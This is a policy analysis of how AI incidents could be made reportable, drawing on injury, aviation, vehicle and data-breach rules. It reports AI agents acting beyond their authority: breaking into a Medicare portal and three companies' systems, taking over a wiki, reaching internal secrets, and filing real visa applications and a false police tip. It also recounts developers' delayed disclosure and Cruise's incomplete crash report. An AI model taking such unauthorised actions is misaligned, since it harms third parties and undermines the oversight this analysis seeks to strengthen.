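Whether an incident is labeled a security breach or misalignment matters because a breach usually comes with a reporting deadline and misalignment doesn't. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the episode either. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm.

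OpenAI nevertheless filed a report with the European Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but wouldn't say when the report arrived. The legal standard is "without undue delay", and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met it unless they know the date. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy.

This incident left an external record, since wikis normally keep a dated history of every edit, and anyone could have seen the posts from the first day. Mission Local places the takeover in May, which means OpenAI confirmed it 97 to 127 days later. But "an agent posts on someone else's website without permission" would be a bad trigger for a high severity class, because it would also apply to every spam bot. This case was interesting because the agents were coordinating with one another, and edit histories don't label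 edits as coordinated.

### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This timing comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

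Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it internally by 12 August, 54 days after the event. The Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about Hugging Face on 24 July, five weeks after the same developer's agent had been inside an Australian government system.

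OpenAI then waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email explained that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read internal files and create a small test file. It added that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

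Calling the event a vulnerability was accurate, but it put a break-in in the same class as a routine bug report, and the agency treated it like one. Its cybersecurity team opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. The team began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

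The public found out on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach at the UN General Assembly in New York (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). That was 97 days after the break-in, with both dates in American time. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

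OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched the handling.

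The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose existing procedures worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed to identify an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

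The review gives less weight to the technical damage than to the gaps the incident exposed in Australia's readiness for advanced AI. This is a problem for any scheme that grades incidents only by damage. Such a scheme would place this incident near the bottom, because the agent read some files on a statistics server. A trigger based on the event itself, such as an agent entering a government system without permission, would have graded it much higher without anyone having to assess the damage first.

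No AI law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting them didn't create a duty or set a start date.

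### Gemini and the three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise featured a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The model stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

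Google seems to have learned of the hacks from Irregular, which says it notified the relevant developers in late July. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google contacted the affected companies but decided that the hacks didn't require public disclosure. Google confirmed them on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had learned of them. Public confirmation therefore came 110 to 140 days after the break-ins and about seven weeks after Google was told.

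Google's reading of the law was probably correct. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that American law doesn't generally require AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that they consider material to investors, but three brief intrusions during a test are unlikely to be material to a company of Google's size.

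Irregular said that the same problems in its testing had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's also involved three companies. Developers that had much the same kind of incident under the same American rules therefore reached different conclusions about whether the public needed to know. With a trigger such as "a model enters another company's system without permission", they would all have reached the same conclusion.

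### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

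Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government and disclosed them in October, along with other "unintended actions" by its models. One of these was the false tip to the Philadelphia police described earlier. After learning that a model had sent the tip, the police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Both incidents had an easily identified external event: an application reached the State Department in May, and a tip reached the police in July. But neither body could have recognised the event as an AI incident, because a half-finished form or a false tip looks much the same whether a person or an AI sends it. Both channels are open to the public, so the model did not have to break into anything, and a trigger based on unauthorised access would probably miss both cases.

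California's law didn't apply, again because nobody was hurt. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like the control incidents in the federal guidance, but that guidance is voluntary, and the agencies published it after Anthropic's disclosure. The White House reacted more strongly than the damage alone would suggest. Its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

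### How long disclosure took

Some of the dates below are known only to the month, so the delays are ranges or minimums.

| Case | Outside event that could have been the trigger | Date | Disclosure by the developer or a government | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim's public notice of a break-in | 16 July | By 24 July | At most 8 days |
| German wiki | Agents' posts on the site | May | 5 September | 97 to 127 days |
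| Medicare portal | Break-in at a government website | 19 June | To the agency, 10 September; to the public, 23 September | 83 days; 97 days |
| Gemini | Break-ins at three companies | May | 18 September | 110 to 140 days |
| Visa applications | First application reaches the State Department | May | October | At least 123 days |
| Police tip | Tip reaches the police | July | Early October | At least 62 days |

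The Hugging Face case stands out because the victim recognised the event and published it. In the other cases, an outside body or website held a record from the start, but the record didn't speed up disclosure until somebody understood it. Six cases are too few to prove much, and they probably understate the problem because the table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed.

A reporting deadline could have shortened only part of these delays. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and 29 more to tell the agency. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI documented the incident on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed the agency, but it would not have affected the first 54 days. For the police tip, nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so even a very short deadline would have made little difference.

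Better detection would help more, but a reporting deadline that runs from when the developer becomes aware of an incident gives the developer no reason to look for one. OpenAI had to apologise for an incident it found by searching billions of old runs, while a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report.

GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. It takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting requirements that several jurisdictions already had. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists mandatory incident reporting as a gap.

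### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of agent hacks. On 21 August, eleven days after the California hearing, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

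This would have been a real change. The definition doesn't require an injury, and because it refers to someone else's system, there is usually a second set of records to check. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. The Medicare break-in probably would too, since the agent retrieved non-public data. The Gemini cases might qualify, depending on what the three companies kept in the systems the model entered.

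OpenAI's proposed definition probably wouldn't cover the wiki, the visa applications or the police tip, because they didn't involve confidential information. It would probably also exclude some serious events inside a developer. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Agents could read 956 stored secrets across OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios. The definition wouldn't count this, because OpenAI isn't a third party to itself.

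The word "could" also reintroduces the need for judgement. An agent that tries a stolen password on a stranger's server and fails has arguably done something that could have bypassed its controls. Replacing "could bypass" with "bypassed" would make the trigger easier to verify, but it would exclude failed attempts.

Reactions to the request were mixed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release, but found the company's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny". OpenAI had backed the bill only after Governor Newsom signed it, and had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on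 evolving threats and needs".

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session and doesn't appear to have changed the law. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still called the definition of a critical safety incident narrow and wrote that no breakout so far had clearly met it. Since New York and Illinois use the same triggers, a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in after their laws take effect probably wouldn't start their 72-hour reporting periods either.

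## What injury and accident reporting rules offer

The agent incidents of 2026 caused no known injuries, so nobody had to decide how bad an injury must be to count. Regulators of workplaces, aircraft and cars often face that question. Their rules mostly depend on what happened after the injury, such as whether a hospital admitted the person, rather than on anyone's opinion of its severity.

### Letting a hospital decide

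The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gives employers eight hours to report a work-related death and 24 hours to report an in-patient hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, in the current online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats a worker as hospitalised only if a hospital or clinic formally admits them as an in-patient to treat or care for them, so a night under observation doesn't count. Amputation includes the loss of a fingertip, even without bone loss, but not a severed ear.

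That last distinction doesn't match severity, since losing an ear is surely worse than losing the tip of a little finger. But the employer can apply it without judging severity, and an inspector who checks later will get the same answer. A hospital will probably admit a worker who loses an ear, so the hospital admission trigger, though also crude, makes up for this gap in the amputation trigger.

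A threshold like this is also easy to change. According to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*, employers once had to report hospital admissions only when three or more workers were involved, and now they must report even one. A regulator that wants more reports under a "significant harm" test can only ask companies to interpret "significant" more broadly.

Aviation rules require a longer hospital stay. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, treats an injury as serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* also lists injuries that count as serious regardless of hospital stay, including most fractures, damage to an internal organ and second-degree burns. The 48-hour minimum screens out short precautionary stays,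 but nobody can confirm that a patient has met it until two days have passed.

Britain's rules, known as RIDDOR, rely partly on time off work. Employers must report an accident that leaves a worker unable to do their normal job for more than seven days in a row. *Types of reportable incidents*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the count includes weekends but not the day of the accident. The report is due within 15 days of the accident. Some "specified injuries", such as a burn covering more than a tenth of the body, are reportable regardless of time off. The severity question on HSE's online form is also a choice between events: a death, a specified injury or more than seven days off.

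Sometimes nobody knows yet how bad an injury is, for example when surgeons are still trying to save a crushed hand. HSE's *Specified, reportable injuries to workers* says employers don't have to file a precautionary report in such cases, but should notify the regulator as soon as a specified injury is confirmed. This reduces false alarms, but it also means the regulator hears later about some of the worst accidents.

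### The same cut in two classes

OSHA also makes employers keep a log of less severe injuries. An injury belongs in the log if it leads to days off, restricted work, loss of consciousness or "medical treatment beyond first aid". eCFR's *General recording criteria* defines first aid with a complete list of 14 treatments, which keeps the term from being as vague as "significant harm". Any other treatment, such as stitches, counts as medical treatment. The classification doesn't depend on who gives the treatment, so a bandage applied by a surgeon is still first aid.

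Suppose two warehouse workers get identical forearm cuts from a box cutter. One goes to the company clinic, where a nurse closes the cut with Steri-Strips, adhesive strips that are on the first-aid list. The other goes to an emergency department, where a doctor puts in five stitches. Both return to their normal jobs the next morning. The employer has to log the second cut but not the first.

The employer doesn't have to report either cut to OSHA. If the stitched cut becomes infected and a hospital admits the worker three days later for intravenous antibiotics, the employer only has to update the log, because a hospital admission is reportable only if it comes within 24 hours of the accident.

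Treatment is therefore an imperfect measure of injury, because it also depends on the nurse's habits, the distance to the hospital and sometimes who chose the clinic. Countries also define treatment differently. Britain's HSE counts a dressing applied in hospital as treatment when deciding whether a customer's injury is reportable, while OSHA in the US counts a bandage as first aid.

OSHA's rule closes an obvious loophole by counting the care a doctor recommends, even if the worker declines it. If a doctor recommends stitches and the worker refuses them, the employer must still log the injury. Recommended days off also count, even if the worker comes in. But if two professionals disagree about days off, the employer may decide whose recommendation is more authoritative, which leaves the employer some room to seek a lenient opinion.

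The same weakness would be much worse in an AI scheme that graded incidents by the developer's response, such as whether it took the model offline, because the developer would know exactly how its decision would affect the severity class. A doctor who stitches a cut is trying to heal the patient and probably doesn't know about the log.

OSHA's rule still relies partly on the word "significant", because employers must also log a significant injury or illness that a health professional diagnoses, even if it needs no treatment. However, the rule names four diagnoses that always qualify: cancer, chronic irreversible disease, a broken bone and a punctured eardrum. A test based only on treatment would miss a cracked rib, for example, if doctors left it to heal by itself. Drafters who know which cases a trigger misses can often add them by name.

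### How soon the harm must follow

A hospital admission shows that someone was hurt, but not that work or a flight caused the injury. Most of these rules limit disputes about cause by setting a maximum time between the event and the harm.

| Rule | Harm | Required link to the event |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | Death | Within 30 days |
| OSHA | Admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Within 24 hours |
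| NTSB | Death | Within 30 days |
| NTSB | More than 48 hours in hospital | Stay begins within 7 days |
| RIDDOR | Death | Within a year |
| RIDDOR | Injury to a customer or other non-worker | Goes directly from the scene to hospital for treatment |

The time limits are somewhat arbitrary. If a worker dies of an injury 31 days after the accident, a British employer must report the death, while an American employer need not. But the limits let a company close its file on an accident, and they help avoid arguments about whether it caused a death months later.

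The limits leave some questions of cause open, since a worker can have a heart attack at his desk for reasons unrelated to the job. OSHA tells employers to report work-related heart attacks that lead to a death or hospital admission, and its local director then decides whether to investigate. The regulator therefore makes much of the difficult judgement after the report arrives.

Employers don't have to establish fault either. HSE's *RIDDOR explained* says an accident can be reportable even if nobody broke the law or was clearly to blame. It is enough that the way people did the work, the equipment or the state of the premises played a part. The company can correct the record if the cause turns out to be something else, as HSE's *Examples of reportable incidents* advises for suspected gas incidents in which an investigation later rules out gas.

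OSHA's reporting clock starts when the employer or its agent learns of the injury. If they learn only later that the injury was work-related, the clock starts then. Employers usually learn both facts at once when a worker falls from a ladder, but they could learn them months apart when an injury involves an AI system.

### Damage and close calls

An event can also count as an aircraft accident when nobody is hurt, if the aircraft suffers "substantial damage". The NTSB defines this as damage that affects the aircraft's strength, performance or handling and would normally need a major repair. Applying that definition takes an engineer's judgement, but it excludes a long list of common problems, including dented skin, damaged wingtips and the failure of a single engine.

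Drafters of AI incident rules could use exclusions in the same way. "Loss of control" is hard to define, but people would argue less about it if the law listed events that don't count, such as a forbidden command that a monitor blocked before it ran.

The NTSB also requires immediate notice of certain serious incidents that involve no injury or substantial damage, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, an airliner landing on a taxiway, or the complete loss of more than half the cockpit displays. Most of these pre-harm triggers describe events that a pilot or mechanic can confirm. The exceptions tend to require a judgment about risk. For example, a collision-avoidance alert counts only if following it was necessary to avert a "substantial risk" of collision, and two pilots could disagree about whether it was.

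An operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one. In both cases, the operator must preserve the flight recordings and all other records of the event until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. An AI law could copy this rule almost directly by requiring a developer to preserve its logs as soon as an incident meets a trigger. The rule would arguably matter more for AI, because a company can delete logs much more easily than it can dispose of a wrecked aircraft.

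### The order for automated vehicles

The closest existing model for AI is a crash-reporting order first issued in 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It applies to named companies that make or operate cars with automated driving, including partial automation that needs an attentive driver.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the latest version, a company has five days to report a crash if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash led to one of these results:

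- a death
- someone's transport to hospital for treatment
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployment
- a tow-away, if the car was capable of driving itself.

Less severe crashes of self-driving cars, such as those with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, go into a monthly report.

Airbag deployment and towing are rough guides to the severity of a crash, because people often escape serious injury in crashes that set off an airbag. But concerns about liability can't affect whether an airbag deploys, and the towing company's invoices provide a separate record of the tow.

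The order uses a 30-second window where another rule might require a finding that the automation caused the crash. The window also covers attempts to switch the automation on that the car rejected. It presumably also stops a company from avoiding a report by arguing that the system had handed control back to the driver just before impact. The order requires no allegation of a defect, unlike the rule NHTSA relied on before 2021, under which manufacturers reported deaths only if a third party had already alleged one. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that those earlier reports came only quarterly and didn't identify which vehicles had automation.

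Under the order, the reporting clock starts when a company has "notice" of a crash. A company has notice once it receives information about the crash from any source, including a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not it has verified the facts. If AI laws used this definition, an email from a victim could start the clock, and a developer couldn't delay it by waiting to finish its own investigation.

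NHTSA used to require a report within one day for the worst crashes. It extended the deadline to five days because companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also called the agency straight away about especially noteworthy crashes. This and other cuts to paperwork helped reduce the estimated annual burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208. A 24-hour deadline for AI incidents makes sense if someone at the regulator is ready to act on the report that quickly, but otherwise it probably isn't worth the burden.

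The resulting data are still incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that most partly automated cars are privately owned and that many record little about a crash, so the manufacturer may never learn of it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can work out crash rates from the reports alone.

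The order also covers only crashes, which require a physical impact, so it wouldn't cover a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance for four minutes without touching anything, even if the patient dies. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told driverless car companies to stop their vehicles from driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. NHTSA could act because it also considers information from outside the crash reports, and an AI regulator would need the freedom to do the same.

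### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024), so the car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet and caused severe injuries.

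NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the version then in force, required a report within one day if a crash involved a pedestrian, so Cruise did not have to judge whether the crash was significant enough to report. Cruise filed its report on time, on 3 October, but did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

That morning, Cruise employees had described the crash to NHTSA in a videoconference without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. When Cruise later released the findings of an outside investigation, it acknowledged that more than 100 employees had already known about the dragging. The company had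 planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions.

According to the consent order between Cruise and NHTSA, the agency had received the full video before the written report arrived. Even so, Cruise again omitted the dragging from its ten-day report. It first mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report (Smith, 2024).

Cruise maintained that its review was reasonable and done in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. It agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for providing a false record. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that by then California had taken away Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars.

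The trigger forced a report within a day, but the crash would have been in the same class if the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped. A human driver set off the collision, and then the software alone decided to drive on with a woman under the car. An AI regulator would most want to know about that decision, which the order left Cruise to describe in its own words in the report.

The form did at least require "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so prosecutors could compare Cruise's answer with the video and show that it was incomplete. California's SB 53 requires only a plain description of the incident from AI developers. A developer that left out the worst part could more easily argue that it had not been required to report it.

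### Where the rules still require a judgement about cause

Medical device rules depend more on judgement. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's Part 803 regulations, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report once they have information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Manufacturers don't have to report if a doctor or another qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part.

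This gives the manufacturer more discretion than an airline or a robotaxi company has, which is reasonable because people with medical devices are often already ill. If manufacturers had to report every death of a patient with a pacemaker, the agency would eventually receive a report about nearly every pacemaker patient.

RIDDOR has a similar exception for diseases. An accident has to be a separate, identifiable event, so years of heavy lifting don't count. For illnesses that develop slowly, employers must report a diagnosis if work is likely to have caused the disease or made it worse. HSE narrows this judgement by pairing particular diagnoses with kinds of exposure, such as hand-arm vibration syndrome with regular use of vibrating tools, or mesothelioma with asbestos. A doctor supplies the diagnosis, and the employer's records should show what the worker was exposed to.

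### What AI rules can borrow

Rules like these would suit break-ins by AI agents fairly well, because a break-in happens on a particular date and the victim usually has its own records. The rules also wouldn't need to establish fault. Google and the testing firm Irregular could dispute who was responsible when Gemini entered three real companies' systems during an exercise, but the companies' server logs would show the entry either way. A trigger modelled on NHTSA's order would give a developer five days to report after receiving any notice, verified or not, that its agent had entered someone else's system.

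Injuries are harder to use as triggers because an AI system's part in them is seldom visible. Witnesses to a fall from a ladder can see both the ladder and the broken leg, but someone may act on a chatbot's bad advice days later in another city, and the doctor who treats the injury may never hear about the chatbot.

The existing limits can exclude such cases even when the agent plainly caused the injury. Suppose the woman in the pharmacy example, who stopped taking her tablets because of an agent's text on a Friday, entered hospital the following Wednesday at 4 p.m. and went home on Friday at 11 a.m. OSHA's limit of 24 hours between event and admission would exclude her. She would meet the NTSB's seven-day limit, but her 43-hour stay would be too short because the NTSB requires more than 48 hours. She would also fail RIDDOR's test for members of the public, which requires her to go to hospital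 directly from the scene, because a text message has no scene.

A drafter could extend the time limit and drop the minimum stay, but that would bring back the coincidental admissions that caused false alarms in the same example. The number of such admissions grows with the number of users. If one person in ten is admitted to hospital in an ordinary year and ten million people use a chatbot today, about 2,700 of them will be admitted within 24 hours regardless of what it told them (10,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 365). NHTSA's 30-second window avoids this problem because the car was physically involved in the crash or allegedly contributed to it.

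HSE's approach to disease looks more promising for such harms. A rule could pair a diagnosis with a documented exposure. For example, it could cover a patient admitted to hospital with dangerously high blood pressure after receiving a message from an AI system to stop treatment. The hospital would have a record of the admission, and the developer or pharmacy would have a record of the message. Somebody would still have to match the two, which probably means asking patients about AI systems when they arrive or giving a regulator access to both sets of records.

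## What breach and outage notification rules offer

Laws on data breaches and service outages have regulated computer break-ins for more than twenty years. Depending on the law, an event must be reported based on the number of people affected, the risk to them, the event's importance to investors, or a combination of measurements.

### Counting the people affected

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the number of people affected by a breach determines who must be notified besides the patients, and how soon. *Breach Notification Rule*, a summary from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that a hospital or insurer must tell every affected patient within 60 days of discovering a breach, however small. It must also tell HHS within those 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more, and the local media if it affects more than 500 residents of one state. Breaches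 affecting fewer than 500 people can be reported to HHS annually, within 60 days of the end of the year. A 2009 law requires HHS to publish a list of breaches affecting 500 or more, according to the Federal Register's *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009).

A difference of one patient can delay the report to HHS by almost a year. If a clinic discovers on 3 January 2026 that it has exposed 500 patients' records, it must tell HHS by 4 March, but if it has exposed 499, it has until 1 March 2027. It must tell the patients within 60 days in either case, so the arbitrary cut-off does less harm than it would if it also determined whether they were told.

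Under most US state breach laws, the first test is what the intruder did with the data. California's law applies when someone acquires personal information without authorisation. New York's has also covered access alone since 2019, so it can apply when an intruder opens a file of social security numbers but copies nothing. Some states also set thresholds for the number of people affected. For example, a company that has to notify more than 500 Californians must also send a sample of the notice to the state's Attorney General.

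The choice between access and acquisition would matter for AI agents, which often read files without keeping a copy. Access is easier to establish, since a server log may record that an agent opened a file but not what it did with the contents. However, these laws cover only certain kinds of personal information. The four private code repositories that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face presumably wouldn't be covered unless they contained such information.

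A count also doesn't measure how sensitive the data are. If an HIV clinic exposes the names of 40 patients, HIPAA puts the breach in the same lower class as one involving 40 misaddressed dental bills.

### Estimating the risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would treat the clinic's breach much more seriously. Article 33 requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 34 requires it to also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high, and neither article sets a minimum number of people affected.

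This creates three classes of breach. An organisation might record the loss of a well-encrypted laptop only in its internal register, which Article 33 requires it to keep for all breaches so that the authority can check its decisions. It might also report a leak of shoppers' email addresses to the authority, and the HIV clinic would notify both the authority and the patients on its leaked list. The organisation decides which class applies, and two privacy officers acting in good faith could classify the shoppers' leak differently.

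The European Commission has proposed removing the middle severity class. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would require a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to create a "high risk", and would extend the deadline to 96 hours (Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026)). Authorities would then hear about roughly the same breaches as the public. Organisations would also use a common EU reporting template (the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*).

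The new wording would also reverse the default for organisations that can't tell how risky a breach is. At present they have to report it, because they can't say that a risk is unlikely, but under the proposal they could stay silent, because they haven't found that a high risk is likely. Organisations often don't know in the first 72 hours what an intruder took, so many reporting decisions probably depend on the default.

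The EU's data protection authorities, who would receive fewer reports under the breach proposals, supported them in February 2026, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament doesn't expect to settle its own until February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Until the two agree on a text, the 72-hour rule and the lower threshold still apply.

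### Waiting for the company's own finding

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives companies the most control over timing. Under Item 1.05 of its Form 8-K, added in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of its own finding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

If a company discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March and its lawyers conclude on Friday 20 March that the incident is material, the filing is due on Thursday 26 March, 24 days after the discovery. The company must reach its conclusion "without unreasonable delay", but whether a delay is unreasonable is also a matter of judgement. If the lawyers conclude that the incident isn't material, the filing deadline doesn't start.

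This makes some sense for investors, who gain little from an early notice that nobody can yet interpret. It would work badly for AI incidents because materiality depends on the size of the company, so the largest AI developers would have the least to report. A $20 million loss could be material to a company worth $200 million and trivial to one worth $2 trillion, although the victims might suffer equally. Item 1.05 also covers only threats to the company's own systems and information, so it probably wouldn't apply when a developer's agent breaks into somebody else's systems.

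### Combining several thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, uses several measurements to judge how serious an incident is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the details. A firm first checks whether the incident affected a critical service, such as one that needs a financial licence. If so, the incident is "major" when it meets at least two of six thresholds or involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss.

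Suppose a faulty software update stops some of a bank's customers from making payments one Tuesday morning. Payments are a licensed service, so the first condition holds. The bank then works through the thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold | The outage | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of counterparties, over 10% of average daily transactions by number or value, or any client important enough to affect the firm's goals or the market | 48,000 of 600,000 clients (8%); 30,000 of 400,000 payments (7.5%); €1.4 million of €20 million (7%); no counterparties or important clients | No |
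| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or likely loss of clients with a material effect | Repeated complaints from different customers | Yes |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions | 1 hour 50 minutes | No |
| Geography | Impact in at least two EU member states | One | No |
| Data | Damage to or loss of data that harms the business or its compliance, or a malicious intrusion that may cause data loss | None | No |
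| Cost | Over €100,000 | €70,000 | No |

The outage meets one threshold, so it isn't major. If engineers had taken 20 minutes longer to fix it, downtime would have been 2 hours 10 minutes. With every other figure unchanged, the outage would have met two thresholds and the bank would have had to report it.

Twenty minutes is a small difference, but the bank's staff, customers and regulator can all tell whether the outage crossed the threshold. The table still requires some judgement, because the bank decides which clients are important and may estimate numbers it can't determine. But nobody has to weigh 48,000 inconvenienced customers against €70,000, because the regulation already sets a threshold for each.

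Media coverage is an unusual threshold because it is external and very easy to verify, but a company can avoid meeting it by keeping quiet. OpenAI's German wiki takeover wouldn't have met it until journalists wrote about it months later. DORA reduces this problem by making coverage only one of several thresholds.

The thresholds would need to change for AI. DORA uses both a percentage and an absolute figure so that the rule works for small and large firms. A lender with 900 clients meets the threshold when an incident affects 91 of them, while a bank with five million clients meets it at 100,001, or 2%. For a chatbot with 500 million users, 100,000 is only 0.02%, so nearly any fault in a popular feature would qualify. An AI regulator would probably want to count people who suffered a particular result, such as a deleted account or a wrong dose, rather than people who used the affected service.

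#### Adding up small incidents

DORA also treats several minor incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria. Suppose the same update tool causes a second outage at the bank four months later, which costs €45,000 and again draws repeated complaints. Neither outage is major alone, but together they cost €115,000, which meets a second threshold. Most firms have to check for such patterns every month.

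Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents. A rule like DORA's could count the 60 deaths from a chatbot's medical advice in the earlier example as one incident, and do the same for the Anthropic model's 20 visa applications.

It is hard to decide what counts as the same cause. Engineers can find and replace a faulty update tool. With a language model, a developer could give the cause as "the model is too eager to finish its task", which would link hundreds of unrelated events, or name the exact prompt, which would link almost none. A developer that wanted fewer major incidents would prefer naming the prompt. Gomez and colleagues' scheme narrows the choice by separating technical, capability and contextual causes and giving them different time windows, but someone still has to assign the cause.

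#### Intrusions without malice

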